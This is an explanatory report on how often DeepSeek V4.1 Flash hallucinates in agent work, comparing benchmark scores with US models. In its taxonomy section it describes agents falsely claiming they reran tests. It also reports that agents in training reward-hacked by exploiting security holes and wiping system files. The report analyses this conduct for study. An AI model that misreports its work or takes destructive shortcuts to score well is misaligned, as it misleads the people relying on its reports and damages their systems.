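# Hallucination in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Agent Tasks

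## The October 2026 report and the model it describes

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. The company released it on 10 September 2026 and released an updated version on 17 October. Anyone can download and run the model, and DeepSeek also sells access to it at low prices. Its design favours use as an agent, which works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results before it continues. Like other language models, it sometimes hallucinates, which means it states as fact something that is false or that nothing in its instructions or its tools' results supports. When the model is used as an agent, it can also act on what it hallucinates.

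*Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026), published by the technology site Tom's Hardware on 23 October 2026, reported that the model "still battles hallucinations in agentic workloads" and that its low running costs "come at a price". The article's web address contains a stronger claim, that the model is more prone to hallucination than proprietary competitors, which the public cannot download. A one-line summary adds that the leading models remain far more capable, but that paying extra for them is becoming optional. Only paying members can read the body of the article. The headline, summary and address do not identify a test, an error rate or a competitor, so without the body, their claims still need to be checked.

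That claim has a weak and a strong reading. The weak one is that the model is cheap and also invents things more often than its expensive rivals, which a fair comparison of error rates could establish. The strong one is that it invents things because it is cheap. Showing that would take evidence of how the design affects the errors, which a comparison between models from different companies can't provide on its own.

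In a May 2025 entry in its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek said it had greatly reduced hallucination in an earlier model, R1. The entries for V4.1 Flash list 19 benchmark scores in September and 11 in October, but no hallucination rate.

### Which version the article describes

DeepSeek released several models in 2026 whose names differ by a digit or a word. "Flash" models are smaller and cheaper than "Pro" models. A four-digit suffix gives the month and day of a version.

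| Date in 2026 | Release | What DeepSeek released |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 Preview | Two models: V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4 Flash, with 284 billion |
| 31 July | V4 Flash 0731 | The same architecture and size as the preview, with new post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes behaviour) |
| 13 August | V4 Pro 0813 | The finished version of V4 Pro |
| 21 August | V4 Flash Vision Exp | An experimental model that also reads images |
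| 10 September | V4.1 Flash | A new architecture with 552 billion parameters |
| 17 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | The same architecture with new weights |

Neither V4.1 Flash nor its October update was a preview: DeepSeek (2026) gave that label to the V4 release of April.

Tom's Hardware tagged its article "V4.1 Flash" with no date suffix, so it could refer to either the September or the October version. The memory figures in the headline, a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage, suggest September because they come from the launch announcement, in which DeepSeek (2026) compared V4.1 Flash with the previous generation. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is the fast, expensive memory beside an AI processor, and SSDs are the slower drives that hold data between uses. The article's date suggests October. It appeared six days after the update, when a journalist writing about DeepSeek's "latest"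 model would naturally have meant the new version. Osawa used "latest" to refer to 1017 in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

The choice doesn't affect the memory figures, because the update didn't change the architecture. But the headline omits that DeepSeek claimed the savings only for the model's KV cache, a store of intermediate results. The model itself is nearly twice the size of V4 Flash.

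The choice could matter a good deal for hallucination, because new weights come from further training, and training can change how often a model guesses. The sources differ on how much changed in October. Riley (2026) noted in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that the model card calls 1017 a "minor update" that shortens run times and outputs. The change log, however, reports substantial improvements across benchmarks. DeepSeek (2026) added in its Chinese announcement that it had trained the update with reinforcement learning based on self-feedback, so that the model could build complete projects, such as games, from scratch. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. This could make a model more careful or more likely to guess, depending on which behavior scored well.

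Comparisons of test results on V4.1 Flash also need to account for the test dates. Developers reach the model through DeepSeek's API, the interface through which their programs send it requests, under the name "deepseek-flash", which always leads to the newest version. A test that called this name on 16 October measured the September weights, and the same test two days later measured the October ones, with nothing in the request to show the change. The older name "deepseek-v4-flash" has also led to V4.1 Flash since September, at least for now. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would answer all V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash too, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported the plan as a retirement. Users wanted V4 Pro to stay, and DeepSeek kept it running.

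A larger V4.1 Pro may be on its way. On 8 November the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that DeepSeek had started limited testing of it. The main evidence came from one developer's private set of 50 agent tasks. The service that DeepSeek sells as V4 Pro passed 32 of them, up from 24 for the August version, and the site concluded that DeepSeek had quietly swapped in the new model. That is a reasonable guess, but DeepSeek did not confirm it, and the company's change log does not list V4.1 Pro. In the latest entry, from 13 November, DeepSeek offers developers search, file reading and other functions of its app. The newest model listed is still V4.1 Flash 1017.

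### Why the model is cheap to run

V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the parameters are in small sub-networks called "experts", and a router selects a few experts for each token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for people who run the model on their own machines, says that the router selects 6 of 384 experts per token and that one additional expert processes every token.

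Unlike most mixture-of-experts models, V4.1 Flash uses more active parameters to write a token than to read one. It uses about 8 billion for each token it reads and about 16 billion for each token it writes, or roughly 1.4% and 2.9% of the total. DeepSeek calls this design a Causal Encoder–Decoder. Computation per token rises roughly with the number of active parameters, so reading a token takes about half as much computation as writing one. The previous model, V4 Flash, used 13 billion active parameters. V4.1 Flash therefore reads with fewer active parameters than its predecessor and writes with slightly more, which complicates any simple explanation that attributes its hallucinations to DeepSeek cutting the model down.

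The other saving comes from the KV cache. A language model uses all the earlier text to write each new word, and the cache stores intermediate results for that text so the model doesn't have to process it again. Long agent sessions produce large caches. DeepSeek puts the size for V4.1 Flash at 890 bytes per token, which The Next Web reported as about a quarter of what V4 Flash needed and about 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model of 2023 needed. At that rate, the cache for a million tokens, the longest text the model accepts, takes up about 0.9 gigabytes. DeepSeek has kept caches on disk between requests since August 2024, so a smaller cache also saves SSD storage.

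DeepSeek passed part of the savings on to its customers. The table compares the new prices with the earlier ones for V4 Flash. The new prices come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, which reported them at the launch, and the earlier ones come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Peak prices apply on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC.

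| Price per million tokens | V4 Flash before the cut, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | $0.007 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.22 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.66 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

The October update did not change these prices. The earlier cut had lowered the price of cached input by more than half, new input by about a third and output by only 9%. Agents benefit most because they reread so much of their input.

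In an illustrative job with round numbers, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files and then calls the model 50 times. Each round adds 500 tokens of the model's own text and 1,500 tokens of tool results. The history never grows beyond 120,000 tokens, but the model receives all of it again at every call, so it processes about 3.45 million input tokens over the whole job, about 97% of them repeated. If the cache covers all the repeated text, the job costs about 4 cents off-peak, compared with 6 cents at the old V4 Flash prices. Without any cache, it would cost about 53 cents.

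Since 1 November, DeepSeek has charged 75 cents per thousand requests to its search engine, including those an agent makes during a task. One search costs as much as generating 1,250 tokens at off-peak rates or rereading 250,000 tokens from the cache. This is a tiny sum, but it makes a search one of the more expensive things an agent does in a single step, while guessing from memory costs almost nothing.

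### How an agent works through a task

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does those things on its behalf, keeps the history of the session and decides when to stop. Suppose that a shop's website shows customers the wrong delivery dates, and the owner asks an agent to fix the program. The work then goes roughly like this:

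1. The harness sends the model the owner's request, together with a description of each available tool and the arguments that it accepts. In this case there are three tools: one reads a file, one edits a file, and one runs the program's tests.
2. The model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format. It asks to read the file that calculates the dates.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the history. The result may be the contents of the file, an error message or nothing at all.
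4. The harness sends the longer history back to the model, which writes the next call. It edits a line, asks for the tests, reads the outcome and edits again.
5. At some point the model writes a message to the owner instead of a tool call, and the harness ends the session. It may also cut the session short when the agent reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model's only information about the shop's program is the text in that history. If it never read a file, anything it writes about the file's contents is a guess. The closing message is also generated text, and the basic loop does not check it against the record of what the agent did, although a harness developer can add such a check.

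Harnesses differ in how they describe tools, how they handle faulty calls and how much old history they keep, so a model's error rate on agent tasks depends partly on the harness. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, reported that DeepSeek specially trained V4.1 Flash for the various configurations of its own product, the DeepSeek Harness. For the October update, DeepSeek also tuned the model for two Tencent products, the coding assistant CodeBuddy and the office agent WorkBuddy. A developer who runs the model in another harness may see more errors than DeepSeek did, or different ones.

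DeepSeek also promoted the October version for what it calls "wish-style" programming, in which the user describes what they want in a sentence or two and the model delivers a finished product. Agents often stop to ask for permission or a preference. 字母榜's *许愿式编程发布，谁说梁文锋不宠“小白”？* (2026) explains that in the wish style, the model asks as few questions as possible and the user inspects the result at the end. The model therefore has to fill many more gaps by itself, without supervision.

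### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the instructions, the history and the tool results. An agent can fill a gap in its instructions without hallucinating. If the shop owner never said what colour the delivery notice should be, somebody has to choose, and the agent may pick green. It would hallucinate if it then wrote that the owner had asked for green. In agent work, hallucination takes four main forms, and the delivery program can illustrate each.

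The most familiar kind of hallucination is the false fact. For example, the agent wrongly writes that Portugal does not change its clocks in summer, and it removes the clock adjustment for Portuguese customers. No file or search result had suggested this, so the claim came from the model's parameters. The agent could have looked it up or written that it did not know, which researchers call abstention. A checker needs a source outside the session to catch this kind of error, because the history may contain nothing on the subject.

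An agent can also invent a tool, or an argument for a real one. In the example, the test tool accepts only a folder name, but the model adds an option to rerun just the failed tests. This is often the least harmful form, since a strict harness returns an error and the model tries again. A lenient harness may ignore the unknown option and run something else, and the model then treats the result as if the option had worked. An agent can similarly write code that calls a function the programming library does not have. Running the program usually exposes that mistake.

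Other claims contradict a tool result. For example, the test tool reports 38 passes and 2 failures, and the agent writes that all 40 tests passed. The correct information is in the history, a few lines above the false statement, so neither better general knowledge nor another search would prevent this error.

The fourth form is a false report of work done. The agent changes one more line at the end and tells the owner that it ran the tests again afterwards, but the history contains no test run after that edit. If the program still works perfectly, the agent would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the finished program, even though it gave the owner a false reason to trust the result. This may be the most damaging of the four forms for a shop owner who cannot read code, because the owner has only the agent's report to rely on.

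All of these except the false fact leave a trace in the session record. A person or program can check the calls against the list of tools, and the final message against the calls and their results. This is tedious over hundreds of steps, but it requires no expert knowledge of the subject.

A reasoning error is different from a hallucination. Suppose the agent correctly reads that the warehouse's clock runs two hours ahead of the shop's, but then subtracts two hours where it should have added them. All its premises came from the history, but it will state the wrong delivery time as fact, so a loose definition of hallucination would include this case. It is more useful to call a false statement a reasoning error if it follows from information in the record by an identifiable bad step, and a hallucination if it has no basis in the record or contradicts what the record plainly shows.

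Real cases are often less clear. Misreading one figure in a very long log falls somewhere in between, and two careful graders might classify it differently. A grader who sees only the final answer cannot make the distinction.

A false report is a lie only if whoever makes it believes it is false and wants someone else to believe it. A model that falsely writes "I ran the tests again" may have lost track of its own session, picked up a habit of ending every job with a reassuring line, or registered the missing test run and concealed it. The sentence reads the same in each case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if a model notes there that the tests never ran but claims in its final message that they did, the case for deception is much stronger. Without such evidence, "false report" is the safer description because it requires no theory about what the model was trying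 to do.

Agents can misbehave without making a false statement. The Next Web, citing Jonathan Kemper's reading of DeepSeek's technical report for the news site The Decoder, reported that agents sometimes cheated while DeepSeek was training V4.1 Flash. They occasionally exploited newly published security holes or wiped important system files in their test environments. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing the job as intended. An agent that deletes a system file does real damage, but it hallucinates only if it then tells its user that the file is still there.

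## How often the model answers when it does not know

False facts are the easiest of the four forms of hallucination to measure in bulk, because a tester needs only a long list of questions with known answers, not a harness, tools or a session record. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers, has such a test, called AA-Omniscience. It produced two alarming figures for DeepSeek's April previews, 94% and 96%, which are easy to misread.

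### How the test works

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions. Its launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2025) lists 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' results page for that version, an agent built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In the accompanying paper, Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) explain that they filtered the questions to keep the test hard for the leading models. A model that fails half of them may therefore do much better on the questions people usually ask.

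The model writes its answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list. It has no documents, web search or other tools, so it has to answer from memory or decline. A second language model then grades the answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the previous grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had agreed well with human graders.

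Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A model then loses nothing by guessing, and Artificial Analysis argues that this gives developers a reason to train models that guess. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer and does not change the score when the model declines to answer.

Version 1.1 came out on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores fell by 2 points on average. The new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The test also counts towards the company's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, in which accuracy now makes up 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination 5%.

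### How the scores are calculated

Let C be the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly, W the percentage it gets wrong, P the percentage it gets partly right and N the percentage it doesn't attempt. The four add up to 100. Artificial Analysis reports three scores:

- Accuracy = C
- Hallucination rate = W ÷ (W + P + N), which is the same as W ÷ (100 − C)
- Index = C − W

The index runs from −100 to 100. At zero, the model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

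V4 Flash 0731, the July version of V4.1 Flash's predecessor, makes a convenient example because Artificial Analysis (2026) published all three of its scores.

1. The model answered 37% of the questions correctly, which leaves 63% that it did not.
2. Its hallucination rate was 84%. Since 84% of 63 is about 53, it gave wrong answers to about 53% of all questions.
3. The index is 37 − 53 = −16, the published figure.
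4. The remaining 10% or so are questions that it declined or got partly right.

A partly right answer lowers the hallucination rate just as declining does, because it adds to the denominator but not the numerator. In the index, it counts as zero. The launch announcement does not mention partial answers, but the scores of Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model from the US company Anthropic, are consistent with this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That makes 23.8% of all questions wrong and leaves about 2.4% partly right. Subtracting only the wrong answers from the right ones gives an index of 43, which matches the published score. If partial answers counted as wrong, the index would be 41.

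### What a rate of 94% means

V4 Pro's April preview had a hallucination rate of 94%. The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it means that the model nearly always gave a wrong answer to these when it could have declined. Combined with the index of −10, the rate implies that the model got about 43% of all questions right and 53% wrong.

The 53% figure applies only to difficult questions answered from memory. It does not measure how many sentences would be false in, for example, a summary of a document the user supplied.

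The rate can also rank two models in the opposite order from the number of errors they make. Suppose that two invented models each answer 1,000 questions, with no partial answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 150 | 50 | 75% | 65 |
| Model B | 300 | 280 | 420 | 40% | 2 |

Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate of Model B but makes about half as many errors, because it lacks the answer far less often and so has fewer chances to guess. Model B is more likely to decline to answer when it would otherwise have to guess.

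A real model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another yet get fewer questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the index at the launch in 2025 with a score of 4.8, had a hallucination rate of 48%. Those two figures imply that it got about 31% of all questions wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is much higher, at almost 73%, but it got only 24% of all questions wrong.

A low rate does not prove that a model is useful. In August 2026, the lowest rate on the results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, which is higher than most of DeepSeek's index scores.

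### DeepSeek's scores in 2026

DeepSeek's models have improved on this test since April. All the scores in the table come from version 1. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives the rates and indexes for the April previews. The indexes for V4 Pro 0813 and V4.1 Flash come from two Artificial Analysis comparison pages, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Gemini 3.7 Flash (high)* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, which don't list hallucination rates. The shares of wrong answers follow from the formulas.

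| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash preview (April) | 96% | about 60% | −23 |
| V4 Pro preview (April) | 94% | about 53% | −10 |
| V4 Flash 0731 (July) | 84% | about 53% | −16 |
| V4 Pro 0813 (August) | – | – | 1 |
| V4.1 Flash (September) | – | – | −5 |

The change from the V4 Flash preview to the July version is the easiest to interpret because the model's size and architecture are the same and its accuracy stayed at 37%. Further training by DeepSeek led the model to stop answering some of the questions it used to get wrong, and the share of questions it declined or got partly right rose from about 3% to about 10%.

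For V4.1 Flash, the index alone fixes only the difference between right and wrong answers. The model got 5 percentage points more wrong than right, so its hallucination rate depends on its accuracy:

| If V4.1 Flash got this share right | It got this share wrong | And its hallucination rate was |
|---|---|---|
| 37%, like V4 Flash | 42% | 67% |
| 40% | 45% | 75% |
| 43%, like the V4 Pro preview | 48% | 84% |

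Artificial Analysis has found that larger models tend to have higher accuracy. V4.1 Flash is about twice the size of V4 Flash and a third the size of V4 Pro, so an accuracy between theirs is a reasonable guess. Its hallucination rate would then be between about 67% and 84%. If the rate is near 84%, V4.1 Flash guesses as readily as V4 Flash 0731 did, and its index rose 11 points only because its accuracy improved. If the rate is near 67%, it has also become considerably less likely to guess. If V4 Pro 0813's accuracy has not changed since the preview, the same reasoning gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 75%.

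Part of the improvement may come from the change of grader in August, between the July and September scores. Claude Fable 5 went through the same change. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave it an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55%, which imply that it answered 61% of questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. By September, Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which imply that 22% of its answers were wrong. The hallucination rate rose by almost 9 points, while the share of wrong answers barely changed. Claude Opus 5's rate also rose, from 50% in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* to about 62%, based on its August scores. The most likely explanation is that the new grader accepts some answers that the old one marked as only partly right.

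If the marking raised the scores of DeepSeek's models as much as it raised Fable 5's, it would account for about 3 of the 11 points between V4 Flash 0731 and V4.1 Flash. The other 8 or so are too many to be chance, which with 6,000 questions moves an index by only about 2 points either way. V4 Pro 0813's 6-point lead over the newer V4.1 Flash is probably real for the same reason.

The −5 applies only to the September version. For the October update, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience among the model's tests but does not state a score for it in the text. The page gives an overall Intelligence Index of 45, up from 39 for the September version on the same edition of the index. That index combines ten tests, most of them about other abilities, so the rise does not show whether the model guesses more, less or as often as before.

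### How US models score

Leading models from US companies do far better. The next table uses version 1 scores published after the grader changed, so all seven models took the same test and were graded the same way. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from a September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

| Model | Developer | Index, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 44 |
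| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 26 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 25 |
| V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 1 |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | −5 |

V4.1 Flash scores 30 points below Grok 4.5 and almost 50 below GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.7 Flash may be the most useful comparison, because it is not one of the expensive flagships. It scores 31 points higher than V4.1 Flash and costs about three times DeepSeek's peak prices, at $0.75 per million tokens of new input and $3.75 per million tokens of output.

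The newest US models were tested on version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the closest available comparisons for their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Scores fell by an average of 2 points on the new version, which would put V4.1 Flash at roughly −7 instead of −5. Individual models moved differently, though, and Fable 5.1 rose by 3 points. Revising the questions changed most scores so little that it is very unlikely that it would close a gap of more than 50 points.

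The leading models differ in how often they give wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its index implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly. It declines or gets partly right more than a third of them. Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68%, but also gets about 22% wrong. A user who can't check the answers would probably prefer Carbon's lower share of wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4%.

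V4.1 Flash does worse on this test than the best proprietary models, as Tom's Hardware reported, but how it compares with the weaker ones is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a hallucination rate of 85% in July, one percentage point above V4 Flash 0731. Not all Chinese models guess this often. In April, when DeepSeek's previews had rates of 94% and 96%, Artificial Analysis listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. Only two versions of Grok 4.20 had lower rates on the page, the better of them at 17%.

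### Whether the score predicts invention by an agent

Tom's Hardware's complaint was about agentic workloads, which AA-Omniscience does not test. The benchmark covers only false facts that the model states when it cannot look up the answer.

One reason to think the score still matters for agents is that searching well takes some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that takes the letters to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing and may then rely on the results.

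The other reason is that an agent has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can look it up. In the delivery-date example, an agent that is sure Portugal doesn't change its clocks has no reason to check. If V4.1 Flash's low score comes from this kind of misplaced confidence, the model will have the same problem in agent work, however good its search tool is.

But the low score could have another cause. On AA-Omniscience, a model that is unsure can only guess or give no answer. It might register that it is unsure and guess anyway, because its training rewarded it for always producing something. The same model might use a search engine if it had one. The test records only the final answer, so it can't distinguish this model from one that doesn't register its uncertainty, although the two would behave very differently as agents.

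An agent that remembers fewer facts correctly can still make fewer false statements if it searches more often. Suppose a job requires 40 obscure facts and searching always finds the right answer. One agent gets half of such facts wrong from memory but looks up 36, so it states about two false facts from the remaining four. A second agent gets only a quarter wrong from memory but looks up just 20, so it states about five false facts. The second agent would score much higher on AA-Omniscience, even though it would make more errors on the job.

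Scores on other tests give some indication of how loose the connection is. The table adds Inkling, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines. Inkling's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*. AutomationBench has agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software, and Terminal-Bench has them do technical work on a computer's command line. The last two columns cover tests where the model answers from long documents it is given. AA-LCR tests reasoning across the documents, while GDP.pdf uses professional documents and requires an answer to meet every criterion.

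| Model | AA-Omniscience index | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AA-LCR | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26 | 62% | 14% | 82% | 24% |
| Grok 4.5 | 25 | 58% | 11% | 79% | 19% |
| Inkling | 2 | 5% | 1% | 77% | 13% |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 1 | 57% | 14% | 80% | 11% |
| V4.1 Flash | −5 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 13% |

V4.1 Flash has the lowest AA-Omniscience index of the five models and the highest score on both agent tests. Inkling scores 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience but completes almost none of the agent tasks. A model can therefore do poorly on factual questions and still finish agent tasks. Some willingness to try may even help. Artificial Analysis notes that an attempt that might fail is useful in programming, where an agent can run the code and see what happens, while a made-up fact is never useful.

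These results are limited evidence about invention, because an agent can complete a task and still invent things along the way, and five models are too few to establish a general pattern. The two document tests are more relevant because they give the model the facts, but their results conflict. V4.1 Flash leads on AA-LCR, which suggests that it uses supplied text well. On GDP.pdf, the two models with high AA-Omniscience scores are clearly ahead, and the other three are close together. Even this is weak evidence of a link, because a model can fail GDP.pdf by overlooking information as well as by inventing it.

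The AA-Omniscience score is most informative about agents that cannot look things up, for example because the harness has no search tool or the company blocks internet access for security. Such an agent can still check its code by running it, but it has to rely on memory for a tax rule or a drug dose, as models do on AA-Omniscience. The September version of V4.1 Flash gave more wrong answers than right ones on that benchmark.

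## Tests that penalise invention during agent work

An agent that can open files has less need to answer from memory. To find out whether it still invents things, a tester has to give it the files, let it work, and compare what it wrote with the files. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* does this for legal work and gives no credit to a document that contains even one serious invention.

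### How the legal test works

The tasks come from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026 by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Each task consists of an instruction, a client's file of relevant papers, and a piece of work that the agent must submit for review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026).

LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task about the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent receives eight important contracts and other papers, such as the company's annual report. It has to find the clauses that take effect when the company changes owner, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The grading checklist has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the papers, and the agent passes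 only if it meets all of them.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, five from each of 24 areas of law. At its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the agents worked in the company's own harness with a simple tool for running code, and a single language model graded the results. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 14.2% of the tasks, while 13 of the 28 models tested passed none.

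Version 1.1 uses three language models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also adds a check for hallucinations, because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly influence which documents lawyers prefer. The check compares the finished document with the papers the agent received. Artificial Analysis classes a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and as minor if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

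A task's score is the share of the three judges who find that the document meets every criterion. One material hallucination sets the score to zero, but minor ones don't affect it. The headline figure, the "Hallucination-Gated All-Pass Rate", is the average score over all tasks.

Suppose a company is buying a chain of bakeries and the agent has to report which shop leases require the landlord's consent to the sale. The rubric has 40 criteria. Two judges find that the report meets all of them, but the third thinks it is too vague about one deadline, so the report scores two thirds.

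Suppose the report also says that the landlord in Leeds has already consented by letter, but there is no such letter in the file. The rubric doesn't mention a letter, because its writers had no reason to expect one, so the judges' verdicts stay the same. But the buyer might go ahead without a consent it needs, so the hallucination is material and the score drops to zero.

| Version of the report | Judges who pass all 40 criteria | Hallucinations | Task score |
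|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 2 of 3 | None | 67% |
| With a lease's signing date wrong by a day | 2 of 3 | 1 minor | 67% |
| With the invented letter | 2 of 3 | 1 material | 0% |
| With the invented letter, and one lease overlooked | 0 of 3 | 1 material | 0% |

In the last version, the invented letter doesn't affect the score, because the report had already failed. This happens often on a test where even the best models fail most tasks. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average number of material hallucinations per task, which is a better measure of how often a model invents things because it includes failed work. Neither figure counts errors that don't reach the document, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or falsely telling the user in the closing message that the agent has read every lease.

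### How the US models score, and where DeepSeek is missing

The table gives results from the top 15 entries on the leaderboard in early December 2026, with each model at its highest listed effort setting. It includes Qwen4 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Gated all-pass rate | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | OpenAI | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
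| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

None of the top 15 entries is a DeepSeek or Google model. Artificial Analysis lists the benchmark on its page for V4.1 Flash 1017 but doesn't state a result in the text. If the model is further down the same ranking, it scored no more than 6.4%, the score of the 15th entry. That wouldn't show that it hallucinates a lot, since it could also have failed on the rubric.

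Among the US models, Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria of any model in the table but also invents the most, with about 200 material hallucinations over the 120 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had about four. Claude Fable 5.2 had about 90, although its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience. How well a model declines factual questions it can't answer is evidently a poor guide to how faithfully it will report on a folder of contracts. Fable 5.2 also hallucinated more when it thought more, with 0.56 material hallucinations per task at medium effort and 0.75 at maximum.

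The phrase "more than its proprietary competitors" is therefore imprecise, because a model with 0.4 material hallucinations per task would hallucinate far more than OpenAI's models but clearly less than Anthropic's or Meta's.

The leaderboard doesn't give pass rates without the gate, but the hallucination counts limit how much higher they could be. GPT-6.2 Astra had about seven material hallucinations, so the gate failed at most about seven tasks that the model would otherwise have passed, and its pass rate without the gate would be between 15% and 21%. The same calculation doesn't give a useful limit for Fable 5.2, because its 90 or so hallucinations could be spread over most of the tasks or concentrated in a few.

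Two other organisations publish ungated results on Harvey's tasks, and these do include DeepSeek. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 private tasks, Harvey's own harness and two judges, with internet access switched off. On 19 November, it listed these pass rates:

| Model | Pass rate without a hallucination gate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 14.2% |
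| V4 Pro 0813 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% |

V4.1 Flash 1017 came 16th of 44 models. With 120 tasks, chance can easily move a score of this size by 6 points either way, so the 2-point gap to GPT-6.2 Astra could easily be due to chance, but the gaps to Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 are probably real. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, which compares older models, reports a similar score of 11.4% for V4 Pro 0813, behind Claude Opus 5 at 17.8% but slightly ahead of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

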